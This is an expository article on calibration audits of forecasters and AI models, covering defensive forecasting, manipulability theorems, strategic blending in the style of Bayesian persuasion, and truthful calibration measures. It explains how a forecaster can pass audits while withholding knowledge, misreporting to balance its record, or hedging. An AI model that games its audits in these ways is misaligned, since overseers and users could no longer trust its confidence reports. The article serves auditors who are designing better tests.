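For an error of 0.1, $N$ is 10 and 1,000 days are enough. The forecaster uses the values 5%, 15% and so on to 95%. Rounding adds at most 5 percentage points of error, and chance adds at most another 5. A slightly sharper calculation in the same paper reduces the 1,000 days to 760. An error of 0.05 takes 8,000 days, and an error of 0.01 takes a million.

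### Forecasting by correcting past errors

The minimax argument proves that a strategy exists but doesn't provide one. A forecaster who wants to bluff needs an explicit procedure, and several exist. The easiest to understand is defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe as a betting game in *Defensive Forecasting* (2018).

A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the forecaster at the odds the forecasts imply. If the forecast is $p$, the sceptic stakes $S(p)$ and the outcome is $y$, the sceptic gains $S(p)(y - p)$. When the forecasts are the true probabilities, these bets are fair, and the chance that the sceptic ever multiplies the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20. Multiplying the money by 20 is therefore evidence against the forecasts, just like a failed test at the 5% level. Conversely, if a probability law makes an event so unlikely that its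 occurrence would discredit the law, there is a betting strategy that makes the sceptic rich when the event occurs.

Now suppose that the sceptic has to announce each day's stake as a continuous function of the forecast, before the forecast is made. The forecaster can then stop the sceptic from ever gaining anything:

- if $S(p)$ is zero at some value of $p$, forecast that value, so that there is no bet;
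- if $S(p)$ is positive everywhere, forecast 1, so that a bet on rain cannot win;
- if $S(p)$ is negative everywhere, forecast 0, so that a bet against rain cannot win.

A continuous function is always positive, always negative, or zero somewhere, so these cases cover every possibility. If the sceptic plans to bet on rain at any forecast below 30% and against it at any forecast above, the forecaster says 30%, where the stake is zero. The forecaster learns nothing about the weather except what it can infer from the sceptic's stakes.

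To get calibrated forecasts, Vovk and colleagues apply this to a sceptic who looks for calibration errors. In simplified form the stake is

$$S(p) = \sum_{i} \exp\left(-\frac{(p - p_i)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)(y_i - p_i).$$

This adds up the forecaster's past errors, with the greatest weight on days when its forecast was close to $p$. A positive total means that forecasts near $p$ have been too low. To find a value where past errors balance, the forecaster repeatedly halves an interval, ten times in the experiments. On 1,000 simulated coin tosses, the resulting forecasts were almost indistinguishable from a running average of the outcomes. When 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly, then climbed again with a pause around 50%.

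Because this procedure is deterministic, Oakes's sequence can make its forecasts miscalibrated. On that sequence the forecasts get closer and closer to 50%, some just below and some just above, so a sharp division at exactly 50% would expose the error. But a sceptic with continuous stakes can't treat 49.99% and 50.01% very differently, and neither can an auditor who reads the forecasts with limited precision. If an auditor uses sharp bins, the forecaster adds the random rounding described earlier.

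This takes little computing power and no intent to deceive. A developer who refits a model's confidence correction after every batch of graded answers is doing something similar, for good reasons.

### How quickly the error falls

Mathematicians are still working out how fast a forecaster who knows nothing can reduce its error. They usually count the total error over $T$ periods, which is $T$ times the average. Hart's bound corresponds to a total of order $T^{2/3}$. Nobody improved on that exponent for more than two decades, until *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered it by an unspecified amount, again using a minimax argument. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) turned that proof into an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*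 (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, about 0.6629. No forecaster can guarantee a total below the order of $T^{0.54389}$.

These differences are small in practice. Leaving constants aside, the old exponent gives an average error of 1 percentage point over a million periods, and the new one gives 0.95. The lower bound would allow an error as small as 0.18 percentage points.

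The rates also depend on how the auditor measures error. Smooth calibration error replaces sharp bins with weights that change gradually with the forecast's value. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting, without randomising, keeps the total smooth calibration error over $T$ periods below $\sqrt{2T}$. After 10,000 periods, that is an average of less than about 1.4 percentage points. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee a total that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

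An auditor who has to allow for every possible process cannot use the lower bounds to set a pass mark that an informed forecaster can reach and an ignorant one cannot. By the minimax theorem, the lowest expected error that an ignorant forecaster can guarantee equals the lowest that a fully informed one can achieve on the least favourable process. Any stricter mark on expected error would therefore also exclude honest experts on some processes. In Hart's example, the true probability of rain is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who knows it and rounds to $N$ values also needs about $N^3$ days to bring the error down to $1/N$.

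### More checks of the same kind do not help

An ignorant forecaster can also pass a tougher test that checks calibration separately on many subsets of days, such as even-numbered days, days after rain, and days when the forecast went up. Olszewski and Sandroni allow for an infinite list of such checks, each of which selects days by a rule that uses only past outcomes and the forecasts so far, including the current one. The forecaster can pass all of them together, with a probability as close to 1 as it likes.

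If the checks select days by past outcomes alone, the forecaster doesn't need to randomise. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) summarises a 2001 theorem in which Lehrer constructed a deterministic rule that passes with probability one when an auditor draws one such check at random from a known distribution. Oakes's counterexample does not apply because it relies on bins that depend on the forecast.

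A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass a likelihood test. In this test, the auditor compares the forecaster with a rival who moves every forecast a fixed distance towards 50%, so that 30% might become 40% and 80% become 70%. If the original forecasts are the true probabilities, in the long run they will give the observed outcomes a higher likelihood than the rival's forecasts do, by an ever larger factor. An ignorant forecaster can randomise its forecasts so that they too will very probably give the outcomes a higher likelihood than the rival's.

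All of these are cases of one general theorem. Sandroni proved a version in 2003 for tests that end after a set number of periods, and Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to tests with no fixed end. They define a theory $f$ as a rule that gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. A test $T$ assigns to each theory the set $T(f)$ of finite histories at which the auditor rejects it. The test has to meet two conditions:

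- **It rarely rejects the truth.** If the theory $f$ is correct, the auditor rejects it with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and this holds for every theory: $P^f(T(f)) \le \varepsilon$.
- **It does not depend on later forecasts.** If two theories make the same forecasts up to some period, then up to that point the auditor rejects both or neither.

Then for every $\delta > 0$ (with $\varepsilon + \delta \le 1$) there is a probability distribution $\zeta$ over theories such that, for every finite history $s$,

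$$\zeta(\{f : s \in T(f)\}) \le \varepsilon + \delta .$$

A forecaster who draws a theory from $\zeta$ and follows it will pass with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon - \delta$, however the data turn out. The distribution $\zeta$ depends on the test, but choosing it requires no knowledge of the process that generates the data. Such a test is called manipulable. If an honest expert fails at most 5% of the time, someone who knows nothing can keep their chance of failing to at most 5.1%.

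The proof has the same structure as Hart's. Nature picks a sequence of outcomes, the forecaster picks a theory, and the forecaster wins if the auditor never rejects the theory. If the forecaster knew the probabilities with which Nature picks sequences, it could announce them as its theory and win with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster can choose a theory at random in a way that does nearly as well against every sequence.

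Both players now have infinitely many options, and the minimax theorem can fail in infinite games. Olszewski and Sandroni therefore let the forecaster use only finitely many values in each period, on a grid that becomes finer so quickly that the total rounding changes the probability of any event by less than $\delta$. They also need a kind of continuity, which they get from the second condition. When a rejection depends only on forecasts up to that date, a test that rejects one theory also rejects every theory that agrees with it up to that date. The proof uses this condition only here, but fails without it.

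Shmaya showed that an ignorant forecaster can still pass even when the auditor may wait for the whole infinite record before deciding and apply any criterion to it. The only exceptions are criteria so irregular that proving they exist requires the axiom of choice, and nobody could run a test based on one.

An auditor cannot avoid the theorem by setting a strict pass mark. The simulated mark in the earlier audit, just under 4 points, is stricter than the 10 points that Hart's bound guarantees after 1,000 periods. But if that mark were fixed, an honest forecaster who spread the same number of answers over fifty probabilities would usually fail. Once the auditor adjusts the mark so that honest experts rarely fail, whatever process generates the outcomes, the theorem applies and an ignorant forecaster can pass almost as often as they do.

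Heavier penalties do not screen out ignorant forecasters either. Suppose the auditor pays the forecaster 100 dollars at the start and fines it 2,000 dollars if it ever fails. An informed expert who fails with a probability of at most 5% expects to pay no more than 100 dollars in fines, and accepts. An ignorant forecaster can keep its risk just above 5%, even in the worst case, so it will accept for any fee slightly above 100 dollars. If the auditor doubles the fine, it must also double the fee to keep the informed expert, and the contract becomes attractive to the ignorant forecaster again.

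### What the theorem assumes

The result is broad because its assumptions give the auditor little to work with. Relaxing any of them might allow a test that a forecaster who knows nothing would fail.

The auditor must be willing to pass the truth whatever it is. This requirement is natural for someone who knows nothing about the process, and Olszewski and Sandroni defend it by arguing that people want to know the odds even when the odds turn out to be dull. An ignorant forecaster can still pass if the test guarantees only that an informed expert has some way of passing, truthful or not. It can also pass when extreme probabilities are ruled out, for example when the auditor knows that the chance of success always lies between 20% and 60% and accepts only theories that respect this. Some other restrictions do help. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) presents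 a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate when the order of the outcomes carries no information.

The second assumption is that the auditor decides whether to reject using only forecasts up to the current date. An auditor who obtains a full theory in advance can do better, because the test can then use forecasts for histories that have not happened. But the theorem still holds if the auditor obtains forecasts only for a fixed number of periods ahead, whether ten or a thousand.

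The forecaster must also know the test or, if the auditor picks one at random, the odds of each. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any way of choosing theories at random, there is some test, with a false rejection rate of at most 50%, that the forecaster will fail almost surely. Such a test can be built by picking one infinite sequence of outcomes and rejecting every theory that gives the sequence so far a probability below one half. A suitable sequence always exists because there are uncountably many sequences, and a random choice of theory can give real protection on only countably many.

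That result helps an auditor little. An honest expert may fail the tests in the proof half the time, and the auditor would have to guess which of them the forecaster is vulnerable to. A more ordinary test, kept secret, could still catch a forecaster who has prepared only for calibration. An auditor could hardly keep a calibration test secret, because it is the first test anyone would expect.

The general theorems also don't account for how much computation the forecaster needs. Neither Olszewski and Sandroni nor Shmaya constructs the manipulating strategy, and it may be very hard to find for a complicated test. This isn't a problem for calibration tests, because defensive forecasting takes a few lines of code.

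### If the forecasts are harmless, does it matter?

A forecaster who knows nothing but passes every test must still give numbers that fit the data rather well, so perhaps people can safely rely on them. Echenique and Shmaya (2010) express this idea in the title of their paper, *You won't harm me if you fool me*.

There is a good argument for relying on calibrated forecasts. Suppose carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of inconvenience and getting wet causes 4, so carrying one is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, leaving the umbrella at home on days with a 10% forecast causes 0.4 units on average, less than the 1 unit from carrying it. On days with a 60% forecast, leaving it at home would cause 2.4 units on average, so carrying it is better. Whatever the forecast, following it is the best single choice for all the days that received that forecast.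 Over the whole record, the user therefore does at least as well as somebody who always carries an umbrella or never does.

Economists say that the user has no regret. Regret is how much worse the user does by following the forecasts than by always taking the single action that would have been best in hindsight. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) notes that anyone who acts rationally on perfectly calibrated forecasts has no positive regret. The result covers any decision with fixed payoffs, not only the umbrella example.

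An ignorant forecaster can also offer guarantees when its forecasts are only approximately calibrated, as real forecasts are. Perdomo and Recht prove that a user of suitable defensive forecasts has a total regret of at most $2B\sqrt{2T}$ after $T$ periods, where $B$ is the most that the outcome can change the loss from any one action. Their proof also requires the loss from acting on the forecast to vary continuously with the forecast, so it does not cover the umbrella rule. For squared error, $B$ is 1, so after 10,000 periods the forecaster's average Brier score is at most 0.028 worse than that of the best constant forecast. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, describe algorithms whose regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ for all users with bounded losses at once, so the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance who will use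 its forecasts.

Someone who would otherwise have taken the same action every day does almost no worse by listening to the ignorant forecaster, but that is a rather low standard. Suppose it rains exactly every other day and the forecaster says 50% each time. The forecasts are calibrated, and the user carries an umbrella every day, at a loss of 1 per day. No fixed action has a lower loss. A forecaster who knew the pattern would halve the loss, because the user would carry the umbrella only on wet days.

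A forecaster can meet a higher standard by also using yesterday's weather. Perdomo and Recht's method then does nearly as well as the best linear formula that uses the same information, so its forecasts follow the alternation. The forecaster is no longer ignorant in the ordinary sense, because it has learned something from the data. But its forecasts are still only as good as the formulas it is compared with, and nobody can guarantee beforehand that any of those will fit.

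Echenique and Shmaya construct a test based on the user's initial theory. A true theory is sure to pass, and a false theory passes only if adopting it in place of the initial one would do no substantial harm. This suits a decision-maker who already has a reasonable theory and is deciding whether to replace it. An auditor can't use the test to reach a verdict that holds for everyone, because people start from different theories. They also find that under some versions of the test, a group of such users collectively rejects most theories, including true ones, while under other versions the group accepts true theories and rejects false ones.

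The harmlessness argument also treats all decisions as equally important. The software engineer who asks an AI agent about a fault in a login service may have one patch that could lock out every customer and hundreds that hardly matter. A guarantee about average loss over hundreds of patches, assuming equal stakes, gives her little assurance about that one. She also can't use the guarantee to tell whether the number is the model's real estimate for her bug, because a forecaster with no estimate can meet it.

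The guarantees for ignorant forecasters hold only while the forecaster keeps seeing outcomes and correcting its errors. An auditor who scores 10,000 answers, issues a certificate and stops sending results has removed the feedback that made the forecasts harmless. If the kind of question then changes, an informed forecaster may still be able to adjust, but one that passed by tracking its past errors has neither knowledge of the subject nor new results to guide it.

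## How a model that knows more can pass while saying less

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can pass a calibration test by reporting them. Many reports that are less informative would also pass, and the forecaster can choose whichever of them serves it best. The informed forecaster is the more important case for an auditor of an advanced model, since such a model probably knows a good deal about its tasks.

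### The forecasting game

Jain and Perchet study a repeated game between an informed forecaster and a user who acts on the forecasts. Each day the forecaster knows the true probability of every outcome. The user knows nothing about the process and has no theory of the forecaster's motives, so he tests the calibration of the forecasts so far. If the calibration error is within a set margin, he believes today's forecast and takes the action that would be best if it were true. If the error is too large, he ignores the forecast, and the forecaster incurs a penalty for that day.

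The margin shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but slowly enough that an honest forecaster fails on a vanishing share of days. The penalty must be at least about 2.4 times an upper bound on the forecaster's daily payoff. If it were smaller, the forecaster might fail on purpose on some days to get more favourable outcomes on the days when the user trusts it. Jain and Perchet prove that any such gain is at most proportional to the number of failures, so a large enough penalty cancels it.

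### Which reports pass

Suppose the true probability is $p_i$ on a share $\lambda_i$ of days, and that on those days the forecaster states $f_j$ with probability $G_{ij}$. It then states $f_j$ on a share $\nu_j$ of all days, where

$$\nu_j = \sum_i \lambda_i G_{ij}, \qquad\text{and calibration requires}\qquad \nu_j f_j = \sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i\, G_{ij}.$$

In words, each stated probability must equal the average of the true probabilities on the days when the forecaster states it. Forecasts that satisfy both equations have the same overall average as the true probabilities but are bunched more closely around it. Mathematicians call the distribution of these forecasts a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of true probabilities.

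Jain and Perchet's main lemma covers processes whose long-run frequencies settle to fixed values. For these processes, the long-run forecasts of any calibrated forecaster are a mean-preserving contraction of the honest ones, and a calibrated forecaster can produce any contraction that uses finitely many values. As in Dawid's theorem, chance averages out, so the observed frequency on the days with a given forecast approaches the average true probability for those days. The test checks only whether the forecast matches that average.

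In the earlier weather example, the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, and both kinds of day are equally common. To produce forecasts of 60% and 40%, the forecaster mixes the two kinds of day in a ratio of two to one. After a wet day it says 60% with probability 2/3 and 40% with probability 1/3, and after a dry day it does the reverse. Two thirds of its 60% days are then really 80% days and one third are 20% days, so it rains on

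$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 80\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 20\% = 60\%$$

of them.

| Report | After a wet day | After a dry day | Variance of forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Blended | 60% (2 in 3) or 40% (1 in 3) | 40% (2 in 3) or 60% (1 in 3) | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The calibration error tends to zero in all three rows. The Brier scores differ because, for calibrated forecasts of an event with base rate $\bar y$, the expected score is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the variance of the forecasts. Blending reduces the variance, which worsens the score.

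No blend can produce a forecast of 90%, because no group of days has an average chance of rain above 80%. Calibration therefore limits how much a forecaster can exaggerate, but not how vague it can be. It also allows forecasts that are badly wrong in individual cases. After a third of wet days, the blending forecaster knows the chance of rain is 80% but says 40%.

### What the forecaster gains

Blending benefits a forecaster who cares about the user's decisions when those decisions depend on the forecast. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, a theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) gives an example. A sales platform knows which products are good. A quarter of them are, and customers buy any product that has at least a 50% chance of being good. If the platform reveals everything, it sells the good quarter. If it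 instead pairs each good product with a bad one and says "50%" for both, it sells half of all products, and every statement is still calibrated. A customer who gains as much from a good product as he loses on a bad one now gains nothing, on average, from buying.

In the standard theory the platform has to commit itself in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. Otherwise, once customers trusted the 50% label, it would put the label on more bad products. Jain and Perchet prove that a calibration test can replace the commitment, because a forecaster who overused the label would fail. Let $\hat u(f)$ be the forecaster's expected payoff when it states $f$, the user believes it, and the event happens with that frequency. If $P$ is the distribution of true probabilities and $\mathcal M(P)$ the set of its mean-preserving contractions, the most the forecaster can earn per day in the long run is

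$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal M(P)} \mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\big[\hat u(f)\big],$$

which is exactly what it could earn in the persuasion problem with commitment. Honest reporting is one of the available choices, but the forecaster will choose it only if no blend pays more. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which builds a benchmark for language models on this theory, notes that the best strategy is often partial transparency.

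Jain and Perchet apply the result to a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a high or a low state. The state persists each day with probability 0.95, so the honest forecasts of a high state are 95% and 5%. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep uncertain users on the site longer, looking for information. For suitable weights on these two motives, the platform's best calibrated strategy is to state 85% and 15%, swapping the two forecasts on one day in nine. A user who follows the more likely state is then wrong on 15% of days instead of 5%, but the platform still passes the test. Forecasts of 100% and 0% would be better for its reputation, but they would not be calibrated.

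An ignorant forecaster can also be calibrated, as the previous section explained, but it gains less. Jain and Perchet show that if the outcomes follow a well-behaved random process in which each day depends only on the last few, an ignorant forecaster can guarantee roughly what it would earn by stating the base rate every day. If an opponent chooses the outcomes to hurt it, it can guarantee only about the worst payoff that any disclosure rule could give at the same base rate. In the sales example, a platform that cannot tell good products from bad has to say 25% for all of them and sells none. A forecaster that knows more has more ways to pass the test, and so more to gain from choosing among them.

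A user who gives up the test and learns from experience can do even worse. Jain and Perchet consider users who, after each forecast, favour whichever action has worked best after that forecast before. The forecaster can always do at least as well with such a user as under the test, and in one example it averages a reward of about 2.55 per day instead of 2. For the first half of the game it says "low" on days with a 20% chance of rain and "high" on days with an 80% chance, then it swaps the two words. The user keeps acting on averages that mix the two halves. If the words stood for 20% and 80%, a calibration test would detect the swap, because the frequency of rain on "low" days would drift towards 50%.

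### Heavier penalties and looser tolerances

Guo and Shmaya find that punishing miscalibration more heavily makes a forecaster's statements more credible without making it reveal more. In their model, a platform incurs a penalty proportional to the average gap between what it claims and what is true. Customers never see its algorithm, but they know its incentives, including the penalty. When the penalty is zero, customers ignore the platform and it sells nothing. At a penalty of 1 per unit of miscalibration, in the platform's best equilibrium, customers buy half the products with the 50% label, so the platform sells a quarter of its stock. At a penalty of 2, they buy all the products with that label and the platform sells half its stock, but customers still gain nothing.

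In older economic models of costly lying, a high enough cost leads to full disclosure. Those models usually require the speaker to say what the true state is, so anyone who wants to avoid lying must reveal everything. A forecaster who states probabilities can avoid lying while revealing less. If half of a platform's products are good, the platform can say of each one, "This product has a 50% chance of being good." That is true of the group as a whole, even if the platform knows which products are good.

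The form of the penalty matters too. If very small exaggerations bring almost no penalty, as when the penalty depends on the squared gap, the platform exaggerates a little and customers discount its claims. Guo and Shmaya offer the property website Redfin as a possible case. Its "hot" label meant that a home had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of 2,150 homes with the label that they tracked around Chicago in 2018, 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. An honest but overconfident algorithm could have produced the same gap.

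A finite test must also tolerate some error, and a forecaster can use that tolerance to exaggerate. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out the best strategy for a forecaster with a fixed allowance of calibration error and a user who believes every forecast. When the forecaster's payoff depends only on the forecast, its best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones, and stay calibrated in the middle. In the sales example, an allowance of 4 percentage points, about the pass mark in the earlier audit of 1,000 answers, lets the platform put the 50% label on 58% of products instead of 50%, though only 43% of the labelled products are good. In a real audit, random variation would use up part of the allowance.

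### What would expose the blending

The blended weather forecasts have a Brier score of 0.24, when 0.16 was possible. An auditor who knew the second figure would see that something was missing, but the record of forecasts and outcomes doesn't contain that figure. An honest forecaster might know yesterday's weather only from a neighbour who is wrong one time in three. She would correctly give a 60% chance of rain after hearing "wet" and 40% after hearing "dry", and her forecasts would match the outcomes in exactly the same proportions as those of the blending forecaster, who knows the real chances. Low refinement is therefore evidence of withholding only if the auditor has some independent idea of how much the forecaster could have known. The corrected GPT-5.2-Codex reports hardly separate good patches from bad ones, which is what one would expect from a model that can't tell them apart, but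 also from one that blends its estimates.

Sometimes the auditor also knows yesterday's weather. When yesterday was wet, the blending forecaster gives an average forecast of 53%, but it rains 80% of the time. A separate calibration check on the days that follow wet days would expose this gap within a few weeks. Passing such checks doesn't prove expertise, since an ignorant forecaster can learn to do it, but it does require a forecaster to use yesterday's weather in its forecasts.

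Foster and Hart provide a way to measure how much a forecaster has left out. They call their method "calibeating", because it beats a forecaster's Brier score by the amount of its calibration error, measured in squared gaps. The rule is the relabelling described in the first section, done day by day: replace each forecast with the average outcome on earlier days when the forecaster stated the same number. The rule needs no knowledge of the weather, and it works on every sequence of forecasts and outcomes. With $K$ different forecasts, its Brier score after $t$ days exceeds the refinement part of the original forecaster's score by at most

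$$\frac{K(\ln t + 1)}{t}.$$

Against the blended forecasts the rule gains nothing, because they are already calibrated.

The auditor can use the rule to measure blending by adding other information. Foster and Hart's guarantee doesn't require the labels to be probabilities, and several labels can be combined. The auditor can sort the days by both the forecast and yesterday's weather, which makes four groups, and predict the past average of each group. In every group the true chance of rain is 80% or 20%, so the rule's score approaches 0.16. After 10,000 days the guaranteed margin is about 0.004, far smaller than the 0.08 by which the blended forecasts fall short. The auditor can therefore show, without knowing the best possible score, that a simple rule using public information could improve on the forecaster's reports.

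The method becomes less useful as the number of groups grows. With 20 stated probabilities and 20 task categories, there are 400 groups, and after 10,000 answers the formula allows an excess of 0.41. A bound that large is useless, because a constant forecast of 50% is only 0.25 worse than perfect foresight. Foster and Hart describe more complicated procedures that combine many sources with smaller errors, but the auditor still has to choose a few categories that are likely to matter, such as the length of a patch or the part of the program it changes.

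A large gap shows that the reports lacked useful information that was available. It doesn't prove that the forecaster withheld it, because an honest forecaster might have seen the same data and missed the pattern. A small gap is also inconclusive. A forecaster with a private barometer could report the 80% and 20% that anyone can work out from yesterday's weather and pass every check based on public information without revealing the barometer's reading. An auditor who suspects this needs another basis for comparison, such as a second forecaster with similar knowledge or questions whose true probabilities the auditor already knows.

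## Choosing an error measure that does not reward misreporting

Even a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has some calibration error on a finite record, because outcomes vary by chance. The forecaster can often lower that error by reporting probabilities it knows to be false. An auditor who ranks models by calibration error may therefore put a dishonest model above an honest one. Since 2024, computer scientists have been looking for measures without this flaw.

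### Repairing the record

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* illustrates the problem with three blocks of outcomes. Suppose 100 fair coin flips are followed by 100 certain zeros and then 100 certain ones. The forecaster knows this setup and learns each outcome before making the next report.

The truthful forecaster says 50% for each of the 100 coin flips, then 0%, then 100%. Its last 200 forecasts are perfect, so only the coin flips add to its error. If $h$ flips land heads, the calibration error is $|h-50|/300$. On average, $h$ differs from 50 by about 4, so the expected error is about 0.013.

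After seeing 54 heads, a forecaster says 50% on eight of the certain zeros and tells the truth on everything else. It has then said 50% on 108 rounds, and the event happened on 54 of them, so its calibration error is zero. After 46 heads, it would say 50% on eight of the certain ones instead. It can bring its calibration error to zero in this way after any number of heads, with about eight false reports on average.

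Anyone who relied on those eight reports was told "50%" about something the forecaster knew would not happen. The misreports worsen the Brier score from 0.083 to 0.090 but improve the calibration error. That improvement can determine whether the forecaster passes the audit. If the auditor fails any forecaster with a calibration error above 10/300, the truthful forecaster fails whenever there are fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads, which happens 3.5% of the time, while the forecaster who repairs its record by misreporting never fails.

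The certain outcomes can also come between the coin flips. In an example from *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), a certain zero and a certain one follow every flip, so the forecaster can offset the error from each flip immediately. A forecaster can also plan the offset in advance. In an example from *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, the coin flips are followed by an equal number of certain ones, with no certain zeros to offset a surplus of heads. The forecaster therefore says 62.5% for every flip and keeps saying it for the certain ones until 62.5% of the outcomes given that forecast have been ones. With 100 flips, that takes about 33 certain ones.

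Misreporting can lower a forecaster's calibration error even when no outcome is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues consider independent outcomes whose probabilities all stay away from 0 and 1. The truthful forecaster's total smooth calibration error, which uses gradual weights instead of sharp bins, then grows like $\sqrt T$. For any such outcomes, some other strategy keeps the total down to a power of $\log T$.

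### Pooling reports without seeing any outcomes

A forecaster that gets no feedback cannot repair its record, but it can still lower its calibration error by being vague. In the earlier audit of 1,000 answers, an honest model stated five probabilities from 50% to 90% and had a calibration error of 2.4 points. Because it got 706 answers right, its error would have been only 0.6 points if it had said 70% every time.

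Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every report with the average report never raises the ordinary calibration error, its binned versions or smooth calibration error, whatever the outcomes. Chance gaps between reports and outcomes add up across separate groups, but they can cancel when all the reports are in one group. A constant report can therefore have a lower expected error than honest reports even when it is miscalibrated. In that audit, a model that said 71% every time would be miscalibrated, but its expected error would be about 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the honest model.

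### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

An auditor wants three things from a calibration measure:

- **Completeness:** if the reports are calibrated, the expected error shrinks to zero as the record grows.
- **Soundness:** if the reports are miscalibrated, the expected error stays above some positive level.
- **Truthfulness:** a forecaster who knows the true probabilities cannot get a lower expected error than by reporting them.

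Write $p^*$ for the true probabilities, $Y$ for the outcomes and $S(Y)$ for the reports of any other strategy, each of which can depend only on earlier outcomes. Truthfulness then requires

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Cal}(p^*,Y)] \le \mathbb E[\mathrm{Cal}(S(Y),Y)]$$

for every process and every strategy.

A measure can easily satisfy two of the conditions. A measure that gives every forecaster zero is complete and truthful but useless. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin flips always scores 0.25. Ordinary calibration error is complete and sound if the forecaster uses a limited number of values, but it isn't truthful.

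The exact definitions of completeness and soundness matter when comparing results. Haghtalab and colleagues check these conditions only in simple cases, such as a forecaster who gives the same number every time. Hartline and colleagues show that a poor measure can meet them, using one that compares the average report with the average outcome and otherwise checks only reports of 0% and 100%. They therefore require soundness for every kind of miscalibration.

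### Scoring a random half of the rounds

Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the incentive to misreport to offset earlier errors. They include each round with probability one half, compute the smooth calibration error on the included rounds, and average it over all possible subsets. A forecaster that balances its whole record this way can't balance every subset at once.

In the 300-round example, a truthful forecaster has an expected error of about 0.0094 under this measure, and one that repairs its record has an expected error of about 0.0069. The forecaster still gains by lying, but it no longer gets a perfect score. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable error, for any process and any number of rounds. The measure is also complete and sound.

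A guarantee that holds only up to a fixed multiple is weak for an auditor who wants honest reports, because a system may still misreport if doing so cuts its measured error by a quarter. The guarantee does rule out the extreme case, in which a false record scores zero and a true one does not.

### Protecting users can reward hedging

An auditor might prefer a measure that limits the harm to people who act on the forecasts, such as U-calibration error. This is the largest total regret that any user with bounded payoffs would have from following the forecasts instead of taking the best fixed action. Telling the truth would be the best strategy if the auditor chose one user's payoffs beforehand. But the worst-off user is identified only after the outcomes are known, and a forecaster can guard against that by hedging.

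Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on 500 days and 80% on another 500. A truthful forecaster reports these chances, and it rains on 110 of the first 500 days, or 22%. A user who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 21% would, in hindsight, have done slightly better to carry it every day, so the error is positive. Had the forecaster said 40% and 60%, the same user would have carried an umbrella every day and had no regret. Users who carry one only when the forecast is at least 50% would still carry it on the right days, and would have no regret even if the weather were considerably less favorable to them than expected. The expected error of the hedged forecasts is therefore almost zero.

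Hedging still harms some users. Someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 30% now carries it on all 1,000 days instead of 500. The measure does not count this loss because it compares users only with people who always do the same thing.

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* shows that scoring random subsets does not remove the incentive to hedge. It also proves that no complete measure can protect every user in this way and be even roughly truthful for all processes. The proof uses a process whose probability starts at 50%, then rises very slightly after each event and falls very slightly after each non-event, with each change half the size of the last. After an event, all later probabilities stay above the forecast that preceded it, and after a non-event they stay below. A user whose threshold is the limit of these probabilities will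 therefore act on exactly the wrong days. This gives the truthful forecaster a very large error, which it could have avoided by rounding every report to 50%.

That process depends on differences far too small to matter in practice, and a little random noise in the true probabilities destroys it. The same paper proposes a measure for this noisier setting. Step calibration error takes all forecasts at or below a cutoff, adds up the differences from the outcomes, and uses the cutoff that gives the largest total:

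$$\sup_{\alpha}\Big|\sum_{t:\,f_t\le\alpha}(y_t-f_t)\Big| .$$

The hedged weather forecasts score badly on this measure. With a cutoff of 40%, the forecasts add up to 200 rainy days, but only 110 occurred. When the measure is averaged over random halves of the record, it protects users and is truthful up to a fixed factor if outcomes are independent. If outcomes are dependent, the factor grows slowly as the noise gets smaller.

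### A perfectly truthful measure for batches

Hartline and colleagues found a measure with no reward for lying at all, provided that the forecaster submits every report before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent. They call it averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. The auditor picks a boundary $q$ at random between 0 and 1, puts the reports below it in one bin and the rest in another, and squares the total gap in each. ATB is the average over all possible boundaries:

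$$\mathrm{ATB} = \mathbb E_q\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\sum_{t:\,f_t<q}(f_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\sum_{t:\,f_t\ge q}(f_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right].$$

It is truthful because the variances of independent outcomes add up. If the true probabilities are $p_t$, the expected squared gap in any bin $A$ is

$$\Big(\sum_{t\in A}(f_t-p_t)\Big)^2+\sum_{t\in A}p_t(1-p_t).$$

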